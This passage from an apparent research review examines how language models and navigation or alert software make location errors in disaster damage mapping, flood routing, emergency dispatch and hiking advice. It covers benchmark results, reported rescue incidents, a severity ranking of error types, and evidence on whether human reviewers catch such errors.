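The simplest precaution is to leave out the place name. On the main test, this would have reduced false alarms from 12.6% to 7.4%, but also detection from 72.7% to 68.5%. Giving coordinates instead of a name might also help, since they had little effect on false alarms. One likely reason is that models are poor at working out which town lies at a coordinate, as GPSBench found. If newer models improve at that, coordinates could have the same effect as names.

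A model can also guess the location from the picture. Chen and colleagues tested this with 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries. For images from countries without a recent major conflict, open-weight models falsely reported damage 19.3% of the time when they guessed a conflict-affected country and 6.9% of the time when they guessed another country. When they wrongly guessed a conflict-affected country, they named Ukraine 58% of the time, including for some images from Canada.

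The guessed location may not have caused the damage report, since something in an image, such as bare ground that resembles rubble, could lead a model both to report damage and to guess a country at war. False alarms were linked even more strongly to dry climates than to the guessed country. The models reported damage in 45.7% of responses to undamaged images of Khartoum, and changing the colours to match those of Rotterdam hardly altered the rate.

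### Flood routes and damage counts in GeoDisaster

Besides judging single images, a disaster analyst may need to measure the flooded area, count the people in it and find a safe way out. *GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,921 tasks of this kind, created from satellite images and map data, including 1,005 on building damage and 600 on flood-safe routing.

In a routing task, a model might have to find the nearest shelter that people can reach without crossing a flooded road, or decide which of several routes is fastest, safest or the best compromise. The models can call 18 tools, including one that plans routes, so they don't have to trace roads in a picture as they did in most of the route tests.

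A program produced the official answers by running each analysis on the map data. GPT-5.5 graded the models' answers, including its own, against these. Hasan and colleagues graded 50 of the answers themselves and revised GPT-5.5's instructions until its grades matched theirs. This is a useful check, but a program could have compared the numerical answers without the risk of GPT-5.5 favouring its own.

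These are some of the results, in per cent:

| System | Answer accuracy | Used the same tools as the official solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 3.4 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B in the researchers' trained system | 90.1 | 98.6 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the two older GPT models is too small to show that it performs better. Its tool scores are all multiples of 1/43, so the researchers probably tested it on 43 tasks, one for each type of question, rather than all 292.

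Hasan and colleagues treat the low tool scores as a sign that the GPT models reached correct answers without using the tools properly. That may be true in some cases, but a model can also validly solve a problem with a different set of tools. The answers matter more to an emergency service, and even the best general model got about four in ten wrong.

The system that scored 90.1% divides the work among several copies of a small model, which the researchers trained on 2,629 similar tasks with the same tools. The GPT models had only written descriptions of the tools. The result suggests that an agency could train a small model to do well on its own routine tasks, but it doesn't show that this system would do better than GPT-5.5 on unfamiliar ones. The overall scores also don't measure how often the flood-safe routes were correct.

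In one case, an untrained version of the system turned a correct calculation into a false report. The flood-mapping tool returned a flood percentage of 0.536728 for an area in Ghana, meaning that about half of one per cent was under water, but the model reported 53.67%. A dispatcher could easily believe that half the area had flooded, even though the map data contained no error.

The trained system made a subtler mistake. When asked which quarter of a scene had the largest area of severe building damage, it chose the quarter with the largest number of severely damaged buildings. Both measures are reasonable, but a crew looking for large collapsed buildings could go to the wrong place.

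### Plans with several steps

A model can also fail before any analysis begins, by planning the wrong steps. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models descriptions of 26 disaster-response tools and 233 tasks that needed one to nine steps. Many of the tools sound alike. For example, one detects objects in fog and another in low light.

Each model had to write a plan specifying which tools to use, in what order, and which results to pass from one to the next. A plan counted as correct only if all of this matched the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 73.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 65.7%, each with the best of five prompting methods for that model.

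Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got only 53–61% of four-step plans right. If it had got each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got 89% of those plans right. The additional errors probably come from connecting the steps, which one-step tasks don't test.

With four of the five prompting methods, the most common first mistake was choosing the wrong tool, which accounted for 50–58% of failures. Most of the other failures began with the wrong input or output for a step. When Llama-3.3-70B answered directly, for instance, it chose the right tools for 61% of tasks, but only 39% of its plans were fully correct.

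Reasoning step by step helped many models but hurt DeepSeek-V3.2, whose score fell from 57.9% to 36.1%. A follow-up test showed that the drop came from a conflict between free-form reasoning and the strict format required for the plan. An agency might therefore get better results by letting a model reason freely first and then using software to enforce the plan's format.

The researchers never ran the plans, so a plan that added a harmless extra step would count as wrong, as would a different plan that led to the same answer. The test is better at showing where plans first depart from the reference than at measuring how often a response would fail.

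### Dividing the work among several agents

GeoFaham, the multi-agent system described earlier, is designed to prevent such planning errors. If a user asks which hospitals are near the 2023 Lahaina fire, one agent finds the outline of the fire and another finds the hospitals. A coordinating agent confirms that both map layers exist and fit together before the system measures any distances. If a layer is missing, the coordinator makes a new plan.

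Danish and colleagues based their 40 test tasks on 17 real disasters. GeoFaham scored 0.940 overall, but the accuracy and completeness of the result count for only 35% of that score, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the answers were right. On accuracy and completeness, GeoFaham scored 0.897, compared with 0.794 for Codex using GPT-5.1 and 0.738 for Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

GeoFaham's lead came from its choice of data, places and dates. Its code scored 0.922 for correct implementation, slightly below the best general coding agent's 0.934.

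The model used for the coordinating agent's planning mattered most. With GPT-4o in every role, the system scored 0.808 on a separate internal scale. Replacing only the planning model with GPT-5.1 raised this to 0.914. Errors still occurred in 61% of runs, but the system now finished all of those runs without an unresolved error, although its answers could still be wrong.

The test is small, and the team that built the system also built the benchmark. GPT-5.2 graded the results, and both GeoFaham and Codex used a closely related model. GeoFaham averaged nearly three minutes per task, which is fast enough for a damage report but too slow for a dispatcher handling a live call.

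### Use by emergency agencies

There is much less evidence about how language models perform in live emergency work. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of a tool already used by a local 911 centre in the United States, argues that misconceptions about language technology, combined with gaps in accountability, can lead agencies to adopt such tools in risky ways. Officials may not know a product's limits, and commercial developers often don't provide model cards, short documents that describe how a model performs and where it fails.

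Finding out where a caller is can be the most urgent location task. *LogiDebrief* (2025) presents a tool that reviews calls after they end and checks, among other things, whether the call-taker confirmed the address before hanging up. This can improve training, but it comes too late to redirect an ambulance. It also checks only whether the call-taker followed the procedure, not whether the address was right.

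The place-name study by Chen and colleagues describes prototypes and systems still in development for damage mapping, and does not establish how its results would apply to live work. Emergency agencies' own error rates for damage maps and caller locations are hard to find. The most useful figures would be how often a model gave the wrong location or damage report in real incidents, and how often staff noticed in time.

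## Reported incidents outside the laboratory

People have needed rescue after planning hikes with chatbots, but it isn't clear in any of these cases that a wrong location or route from the chatbot was the cause. Location errors by older automated systems are better documented. In January 2025, one such system sent an evacuation warning meant for one part of Los Angeles County to nearly 10 million people.

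### The Mount Shasta rescue

On 31 August 2026, rangers rescued three novice hikers from Mount Shasta in northern California. The hikers told the county sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and what to pack, according to ABC30's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026).

The three hikers had left their camp for the summit at 3 a.m. the day before. The sheriff's office advises hikers to turn back if they haven't reached the top by noon, but the three kept going and got there at 7 p.m. An hour into the descent, in the dark, they phoned for directions. They then strayed off the route into a steep canyon, where they spent the night, one of them with an injured knee.

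The sheriff's office has its own records of the phone call and the rescue, but its account of Gemini's advice comes from the hikers. The clearest complaint is that Gemini, according to the office, told the hikers to bring far less food and water than they needed.

Whether Gemini underestimated the travel time is less certain. Moon (2026), in *PSA*, writes that Gemini "reportedly" told the group the climb would take eight hours. The sheriff stated only that the group had planned an eight-hour ascent, which took 16 hours.

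The statement doesn't say that Gemini gave the hikers a wrong route. They got lost in the dark, and the sheriff's office says serious accidents on this route happen when people wander into the same canyon. The transcript would show what the hikers asked and whether Gemini mentioned the noon deadline.

Bad advice was also not the only reason the climbers were stranded. An eight-hour climb that starts at 3 a.m. ends at 11 a.m., so by noon they could tell that the plan had failed. Nick Meyers, the US Forest Service's lead climbing ranger on the mountain, credited them with doing some research but added, "I think they kind of turned their brains off" (Peterson, 2026, *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*).

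### The teenager on Crown Mountain

On 4 October 2026, a helicopter crew rescued a 16-year-old from a cliff on Crown Mountain, near Vancouver. The first reports blamed Anthropic's Claude. Haro (2026) writes in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* that the teenager asked Claude for a route from neighbouring Grouse Mountain, and it sent him off course to the foot of a climbing route called Widowmaker Arete. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Teenage AI Meat Proxy Stranded on "Widowmaker" Mountain After Following AI Instructions* that Claude instead led him off the trail on the way back down. Either error would be serious, since the search manager said a fall could have killed him.

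A few days later, the teenager gave a different account. He said he had spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. He said he had then turned onto an unmarked route by accident (Haro, 2026, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*).

The teenager knows better than the first reporters how he planned the trip, although he is relying on memory, not a record of what Claude wrote. If he is right, he made the route error himself. Neither article describes a problem with the packing advice. Someone who read only the first articles would have counted this as a route error by a language model.

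### Accounts from rangers and rescue teams

The strongest evidence of a location error by a chatbot comes from a case with no reported injury. Meyers described meeting a man near Mount Shasta carrying an AI-generated map. Peterson reports that the map put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Barmann (2026), in *Rangers Warn Hikers to Stop Using AI to Plan Wilderness Trips*, describes what is probably the same map and says it came from ChatGPT and had invented routes and incorrect place names. A ranger who knows the area saw the map, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation, as it does for the Gemini advice.

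Meyers also described a woman who camped in an area clearly marked with "no camping" signs and told rangers that ChatGPT had said she could. If she reported this correctly, ChatGPT was wrong about a rule rather than a location, route, travel time or supplies, which makes this the closest of these cases to a zoning mistake.

In an earlier case, in spring 2025, two hikers in flat-soled sneakers had to call for help in the snow on Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver. They had planned the trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps, according to *Wrong Trail* (Landymore). The rescue team brought them boots and later warned that such tools "are not always best for backcountry navigation" (Squamish Reporter, 2025). It isn't clear whether the hikers asked either tool about snow.

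Ordinary mapping software can also get travel times badly wrong. *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours* (Steacy, 2026) reports on hikers who needed rescue from a very difficult trail in British Columbia after planning with Google Maps. The local rescue team said that Google Maps had estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for the 18 km hike, which climbs over 1,300 metres. That is less than half the 12 to 14 hours the hike takes, according to The Next Summit (2026). The Mount Shasta hikers might therefore have planned no better with Google Maps than with Gemini.

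### Navigation apps during wildfires

The remaining incidents involve conventional software, not language models. In December 2017, as wildfires burned in Los Angeles, police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because the apps were steering them onto open streets in burning neighbourhoods. The error probably arose like this:

1. Fire closes or blocks a main road, and residents leave the streets nearby.
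2. The app detects little traffic on those streets and gives them short driving times.
3. Nobody has marked the streets as closed in the app's data.
4. The routing algorithm finds the fastest way through its map, which now runs through the evacuated area.

Missing data caused this route error, and the fix was to change the data. Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, worked with the city to close about 110 dangerous road segments, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

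It is less clear how close anyone came to the flames. Officials at roadblocks had to turn back drivers whose apps had sent them there, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). A city councilman also complained in a motion that apps were guiding drivers into evacuation areas, according to the Orange County Register's *Waze, Google Maps make traffic matters worse during Skirball and Creek fires* (2017). But a police spokesperson said the department knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire, and that its warning to avoid the apps was a precaution, according to Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*.

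These accounts can all be true, because a driver stopped at a roadblock would not reach the fire. CBS News reported that police had posted officers at key junctions to keep drivers away from it.

### The collapsed bridge

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, that had no roadblock. The Associated Press reported that his family sued Google for negligence, saying he had been following Google Maps (Schoenbaum, 2023).

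The lawsuit includes emails from another resident, who told Google about the bridge in September 2020, two years before the death. In November 2020, Google confirmed that it had received the report and was reviewing the change. The family claims that Google took no further action. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

If the family is right, the route was wrong because the map data still included the road across the missing bridge. WCNC, a local television station, described screenshots in which the MapQuest app showed a gap in the road and Google Maps did not. Language models in the laboratory tests often routed through roads that the map showed as closed, but in this case the map showed no closure.

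Straight Arrow News' *Family sues Google over man's death after he followed Maps' directions* reports that, according to the state highway patrol, barriers at the collapsed bridge had been removed because of vandalism. The family sued the owners of the land as well as Google. The death and the collapse are not in doubt, but Google's share of the responsibility was for the court to decide.

### The Los Angeles County evacuation alert

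Official accounts explain the Los Angeles alert in much more detail. On 9 January 2025, the county tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire, one of several wildfires burning at the time. Los Angeles County (2025) describes the alert system in a letter to Congress, and the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025) summarises what went wrong. Together they give this sequence:

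1. Operators wrote the warning and selected the correct evacuation area in software made by a company called Genasys.
2. The software was supposed to send the message and the area's polygon to the federal alert system, which passes warnings to mobile phone networks.
3. The polygon didn't reach the federal channel for phone alerts.
4. The software didn't tell the operators that the polygon was missing.
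5. At 3:56 p.m., the warning went to the whole county.

The county cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. This was a location error and a false alarm on a huge scale. The county says it knows of no obvious problem on the operators' screens, and that the mistake became apparent only after the public received the message.

The cause of the missing polygon is still disputed. Genasys blames a local network disruption and says that this "wasn't a software failure", while Garcia's office says it was. The county adds that Genasys traced the problem to one version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. A network fault may well have lost the polygon, but the software also had a design fault, because it let an alert go out without one.

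Garcia's report had suggested that the county's independent review of the fires could test Genasys's explanation. However, the 130-page review doesn't mention the mistaken alert, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*. One county official said the review covered only two other fires.

Some phones also received repeated alerts over the following days. In April 2025, the county relayed an early explanation that phone equipment coming back online after losing power had caused the repeats. A month later, Garcia's office rejected downed cell towers as the cause and blamed network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers.

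The software now warns operators before they send a county-wide alert. An agency could use the same check if a language model prepared the request, since a model can also leave out the area. Clearer wording would also have helped, because Garcia's office found that the original message was vague about where it applied, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that it wasn't meant for them. KNX News reports that officials thought the error made later alerts less credible, which could make people slower to leave when a warning is real.

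### Errors inside agencies

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a language model's location error changing an agency's zoning, dispatch or evacuation decision. This is weak evidence that such errors haven't happened, because people outside the agency would find them harder to notice. A rescued hiker can tell a ranger which chatbot gave the advice, but if an ambulance goes to the wrong street, the dispatch record may contain only the wrong address unless the agency also records that a model supplied it.

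### What case reports can show

A detailed case report can show how an error led to harm and which safeguard failed, but not how often the error happens, because the news doesn't cover people who plan a hike with a chatbot and get home safely.

Some rescued hikers will have used AI even if it has no effect on safety. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year, according to Peterson. Mount Shasta averages a dozen rescues a year. If 26% of hikers there also used AI, and it didn't affect their risk, about three of the twelve rescues would involve an AI user. A single rescue linked to Gemini therefore can't show that Gemini makes hiking more dangerous.

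Total rescue numbers don't settle the question either. Meyers expected 2026 to be an average year on Mount Shasta. Peterson writes that calls to search and rescue in Wyoming have fallen to 312 so far in 2026, from 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. But the article appeared in late October, and at the same pace the 2026 total would be about 385, between the totals for the previous two years. Weather and visitor numbers also affect these totals and could hide a modest increase or decrease caused by AI.

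People also make the same mistakes without any reported use of AI. In October 2026, rescuers found two more hikers on Mount Shasta who had planned for a single day and lacked adequate food, water and clothing. ABC News' *Hikers rescued from California mountain after being stranded for 36 hours* (2026) doesn't mention a chatbot. Rescue teams could learn more by asking every rescued group, as well as hikers who returned safely, which tools they had used. They would also need to compare people of similar experience, since novices may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to get lost.

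The same problem applies to the Los Angeles alert. Genasys says its software cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert from 40–60 minutes in earlier fires to 6 minutes. The county also describes its previous method, in which staff drew the areas by hand, as slow and prone to errors. The mistaken alert was a serious failure, but without the software the county might have warned people later and less accurately.

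## Which failures are catastrophic

A location error is catastrophic when it can kill people and nobody is likely to catch it in time. By that standard, the worst errors are an evacuation area that leaves out people at risk, a route into fire or water, a failure to identify damage where people are trapped, and a wrong address in a life-threatening emergency. Most zoning errors are less dangerous, but mistakenly leaving a house out of a flood zone can also lead to deaths, perhaps many years later.

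None of the tests described so far measured harm to people, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the test results, the reported incidents, and evidence about delay and human review.

### Six criteria

Six questions help to separate an expensive error from a catastrophic one:

1. How bad is the harm? A wrong planning refusal costs money, while a wrong address can cost a life.
2. Can anyone reverse it? A council can redraw a boundary, but an ambulance crew can't get back the ten minutes it spent on the wrong street.
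3. How many people does one error reach? A bad route may affect one car, while a bad evacuation area can affect a whole town.
4. How long is there to catch it? A planning officer may have weeks, and a dispatcher less than a minute.
5. Is it silent? A crew that finds a road closed knows something is wrong, but a family that receives no evacuation warning doesn't.
6. Do many users get the same error? If they do, asking a second agency or a second model won't help much. In the place-name experiment, even a majority vote of 27 models removed little of the bias.

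The table rates an error as catastrophic if it could plausibly kill someone before anyone corrected it. It does not add up points for the six answers, because a total could rank a trivial error that reached a million people above a fatal one. "Shared" means many users are likely to get the same error.

| Error | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | People reached | Time to catch it | Silent? | Shared? | Rating |
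| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning: misplaced boundary | Wrong permit or refusal | Usually, at a cost | A few households | Weeks to years | Often | Sometimes | Serious |
| Zoning: parcel wrongly outside a flood zone | Deaths in a flood | Only before building | One household | Years | Yes | Sometimes | Catastrophic if someone builds there |
| Zoning: error copied into a national dataset | Many wrong decisions | Difficult | Up to thousands | Years | Yes | Yes | Serious, or catastrophic for hazard data |
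| Routing: detour | Lost minutes | No | One trip | Minutes | Often | Sometimes | Minor, except in an emergency |
| Routing: closed road shown as open | Delay or a crash | Usually | Everyone sent that way | Minutes | Until the driver sees it | Yes | Serious, or catastrophic without a barrier |
| Routing: route into fire or water | Deaths | No | One car to a whole convoy | Minutes | Often | Yes | Catastrophic |
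| Disaster: false alarm | A rescue team in the wrong place | Partly | One site to a whole county | Minutes to hours | No | Often | Serious when teams are scarce |
| Disaster: missed damage | Trapped people die | No | One building to a district | Hours | Yes | Often | Catastrophic |
| Disaster: wrong address | Help arrives too late | No | Usually one household | Minutes | Until the crew arrives | Rarely | Catastrophic if life is at risk |
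| Disaster: evacuation area leaves people out | Many deaths | No | Up to thousands | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic |

The ratings describe how severe each error's consequences are, not how often it happens, so a frequent minor error can do more total harm than a catastrophic one that almost never occurs.

### Who would notice the error

In zoning, a single shifted map layer can wrongly place one parcel inside a restricted area and another outside it. An owner whose house is wrongly mapped inside a conservation area has a reason to object when the council refuses new windows. But if a parcel is wrongly mapped outside a flood zone, the owner gets permission to build and has no reason to question the map, so the error is unlikely to be caught, even over years, unless someone checks for it.

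An error does more harm once it is copied into a national dataset. A tree recorded in the wrong garden is still a minor problem, but a wrong flood boundary could mislead insurers, builders and emergency planners. About a third of Extract's drafts fall below its developers' standard, so a reviewer who approves one carelessly could easily spread an error. Copies that other organisations have already downloaded stay wrong even after the original record is corrected.

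National maps also depend on local people to report mistakes, and small communities may be less able to do this. Law360's *GAO Says FCC Needs To Ease Broadband Map Issues* reports that government auditors recommended that the Federal Communications Commission work with smaller communities on the process for challenging the US broadband map's data.

When directions lead onto a closed road, the outcome depends largely on whether a physical barrier stops the driver. If one does, the error only causes a delay. The collapsed bridge in North Carolina had no barrier, and a driver died. A route into a wildfire is worse because smoke may hide the danger until the driver can't turn round, and an app that sends hundreds of cars the same way can also block the road out.

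False alarms are easier to detect than missed warnings. Los Angeles County cancelled its mistaken alert within three minutes. If the alert had instead left out one street beside the fire, residents there would have had no message to question, and the software might still have reported a successful alert.

If a model reports that a destroyed building is intact, rescuers may never go there. A false alarm can also kill someone if it sends the only rescue team to an intact building while people are trapped elsewhere, but the team will discover the mistake when it arrives.

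### Why average error is a poor guide

An error of 200 metres can put a rescue crew on the wrong bank of a river or at the wrong end of a smoke-filled tunnel. The same error hardly matters in a regional plan; on a 1:250,000 map, it is less than a millimetre.

Even on open ground, the search gets harder faster than the distance suggests. If a crew knows only that a caller is within a certain radius, the area to search grows with the square of that radius:

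$$\frac{\pi \times 200^2}{\pi \times 50^2} = 16$$

A crew that needs one minute to search a circle with a 50-metre radius would need 16 minutes to search one with a 200-metre radius.

The average also hides rare large errors, as it can in the GPSBench distance scores. Suppose system A places every emergency call 20 metres from the caller, while system B places 99% of calls exactly and the other 1% two kilometres away. Both average 20 metres of error. System A gets nearly every crew within sight of the caller, but system B sends one crew in a hundred to another neighbourhood. Copenhagen's emergency service handles about 130,000 calls a year, according to *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021). System B would misplace about 1,300 of those calls.

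### Location rules for emergency calls

Regulators of emergency calls have already faced this problem, and their rules set limits for a stated share of calls. As of August 2026, eCFR's *911 Service* requires US mobile networks to supply either a street address with details such as the flat number, or a position within 50 metres, for 80% of wireless 911 calls. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) also recommends 50 metres for 80% of mobile emergency calls.

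Such a rule sets no limit on errors in the remaining 20%, which could be 60 metres off or six kilometres off. An older US standard for phones that work out their own position outdoors has a second limit for larger errors. It requires positions to be within 50 metres for 67% of calls and within 150 metres for 90%, and a position counts only if it arrives within 30 seconds. However, networks may exclude up to 15% of counties or call-centre areas from the 150-metre limit because of heavy forest, and a lost hiker may be calling from one of those areas.

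Wireless carriers once wanted to average their accuracy in locating 911 callers over large regions. APCO International's *FCC Accuracy Requirements for Wireless Carriers* explains that good results in cities would then have hidden poor ones in rural counties. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled this out in *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2010), which requires carriers to meet the standard in each county or call-centre area. The FCC warned of "potentially life-threatening delays" when crews can't trust the location they receive. An agency that accepts a language model because of its national average accuracy would run the same risk, since the average could hide counties where the model does poorly.

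The EU's approach is closer to what a rescuer needs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/444* (2023) requires countries to state location accuracy for mobile calls as the maximum radius of the search area. It also notes that the accuracy rescuers need may differ between cities and the countryside. A 50-metre radius can cover several hundred people in a street of flats, while a helicopter crew over open moorland might find a caller from much further away.

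When US networks supply an emergency caller's height, it must be accurate to within 3 metres, or roughly one storey, for 80% of calls from phones that can measure it. Networks must give this as height above the ellipsoid that coordinate systems use, which in much of the United States differs from height above sea level by around 30 metres. A model that confused the two could send firefighters to a floor ten storeys from the caller.

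These rules apply to phone networks, and using the 80% figure as a standard for language models would be a mistake. The rules allow large errors partly because phones can't always get a good signal. That reason doesn't apply when a model changes a correct address, and the model's errors add to the phone's.

### How delay affects survival

The danger of delay from a wrong address is clearest in cardiac arrest. In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024) studied 3,723 patients in the Netherlands who had witnessed cardiac arrests caused by ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that an electric shock can end. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive.

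About half of these patients survived. If a wrong address adds five minutes, and the 6% applies to each minute in turn, the survival rate becomes

$$50\% \times 0.94^5 \approx 37\%$$

For 100 such patients, that means about 13 more deaths. Volunteers with public defibrillators may not make up for the mistake, because Dutch dispatch centres alert them by text message and a wrong address could misdirect them too.

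This calculation assumes that the delay itself causes the deaths. Patients who wait longer may differ in other ways, although Stieglis and colleagues adjusted for age, bystander resuscitation and several other factors. They also found that the first shock worked less often after a longer wait, which makes a direct effect more likely.

*Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites large registries in which each extra minute of response time reduced the odds of survival without serious brain damage by 10–15%. Among its own patients, those who waited longer for medical contact were more likely to regain a heartbeat, but its title suggests that differences between the patients may explain this. Patients who regain a heartbeat can also still die.

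*Timing is survival* uses a formula to estimate survival in two places in Norway. The estimate is 47.7% in Bergen, where an ambulance takes about 10 minutes, and 9.2% in the island municipality of Lurøy, where it takes about 33. The same formula predicts 98.5% survival in Bergen if people call ten minutes earlier, which is far too optimistic. The figures are therefore better as an illustration than as a forecast.

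Long waits for an ambulance are dangerous, so targets limit them as well as the average response time. For the most urgent calls in England, the targets are a mean response of 7 minutes and 90% of responses in less than 15, according to *Modelling emergency response times for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest (OHCA) patients*. With only a target for the mean, a service could offset a few very late ambulances with many quick ones.

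Small delays also add up across a country. In January 2024, the FCC said that as many as 23 million wireless calls a year may have gone to the wrong 911 centre because networks routed them by the location of the cell tower rather than the caller. In *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls*, it estimated that better routing would save 13,837 lives a year, assuming that help arrived one minute sooner. If both estimates refer to the same calls, that is one life for roughly every 1,700 misrouted calls. A dispatcher could make this kind of error for years without seeing a death that was clearly caused by it.

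### Whether human review catches the errors

The studies below show that people checking a model's answers can accept wrong ones and reject correct ones. This matters because developers and agencies often respond to concerns about errors by saying that a person will check the answer. Most of the studies tested doctors or other health workers, and none tested people checking maps, so the results can't give an error rate for dispatchers or planners.

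People sometimes follow wrong advice from an automated system and make errors they would have avoided on their own, which is called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A planning officer may similarly approve a wrong boundary after seeing fifty correct ones in a row.

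Time pressure can make the resulting errors larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but it also led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but the estimates were further from the truth. The study didn't test judgements of distance, but a reviewer in a hurry might similarly accept a boundary that is 300 metres out instead of 50.

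Some evidence is encouraging. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI information and recommendations as without AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

One reason is that many clinicians had made up their minds before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians who had already chosen the right answer kept it 29 times and changed it twice after seeing a wrong recommendation. Those who saw a wrong recommendation before answering got six decisions right and six wrong. Based on these few cases, a dispatcher should probably write down the caller's address before looking at the model's.

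People who decide before seeing advice may then ignore it, even when it is good. In the same experiment, clinicians who had chosen a wrong answer kept it 51 times after seeing a correct recommendation and switched to the right one 15 times.

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen also gained little from correct advice. In the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, software analysed emergency calls and displayed an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The researchers hid a random half of the alerts. Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

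False alarms may explain why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts more often. About 82% of the alerts in the group that saw them were wrong. The trial didn't test this explanation, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat false alarms as harmless. If a model keeps reporting damage in intact streets, its users may learn to ignore it even when the damage is real.

How much work checking takes also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its answers are harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help. Reading an address back to a caller takes seconds, but checking every street along the edge of an evacuation area takes much longer, and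 redrawing the edge takes longer still.

Some research may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine tested online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in the result, while the four that found no evidence tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Professional dispatchers probably check more carefully than online workers, but the mammogram experiment shows that expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias.

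Even good reviewers miss some errors. If dispatchers caught 90% of system B's 1,300 misplaced calls, 130 crews a year would still go to the wrong place. Catching 90% would also require information that doesn't come from the model, such as the caller's own words. A reviewer who sees only a neat polygon cannot tell that it should have included a nursing home.

### DisasterLex and its criticality score

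One research system builds a measure of seriousness into its answers. Xiao, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *DisasterLex*, describe a tool that turns questions about disasters in Texas into searches of a map database. A user might ask how many hospitals in a county are in flood-prone areas. Before answering, a language model reads the question and assigns a criticality level from 1 to 5:

1. Monitor: routine planning.
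2. Advisory: an official watch for possible danger.
3. Action: a warning, or danger expected within hours.
4. Urgent: the disaster is already affecting people.
5. Critical: a catastrophe or mass casualties.

Questions about the past, planning or hypothetical events can't go above level 3. Advice at levels 1 and 2 is limited to information, level 3 allows recommendations for an active response, and levels 4 and 5 allow life-saving missions.

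The score measures how urgent the situation in the question is, not how much harm a wrong answer would do. A question about where to build a permanent shelter gets at most 3, although a mistake could put hundreds of people in a flood zone for decades. The rules can also conflict. Any mention of a Category 5 hurricane requires level 5, but another rule limits the question "What if a Category 5 hurricane hit Galveston?" to at most 3.

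A high level also allows the strongest recommendations when errors are most dangerous and reviewers have the least time. An agency could use the score to decide which questions need a second person to check them, but it would have to judge separately what happens if the answer is wrong.

DisasterLex isn't accurate enough to do without that review. With seven models, most of them small or inexpensive, it averaged between 1.65 and 3.56 out of 5 on 75 test questions. It scored highest, up to 4.56, on disclosing missing data, which helps prevent silent errors. It did worst on questions that combine several tables, where no model reached 3. Its database divides Texas into hexagons of about 0.74 square kilometres, or roughly 900 metres across, which is too coarse for deciding which side of a street to evacuate.

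Xiao and colleagues rule out using the system to make operational decisions on its own, to generate evacuation orders, or in any situation where the absence of an expert could endanger lives. A qualified analyst must review the output before anyone acts on it, and operators need training in the system's limits.

They also warn that confident, well-formatted answers in the style of an official incident command can make operators defer to the system, especially under time pressure. Yet they encourage this style by telling the model that it is "an Incident Command analyst". The ban on automatic evacuation orders is sensible, but human review adds little protection if the human analyst has only 30 seconds to approve a polygon.

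## How an agency should test a model before use

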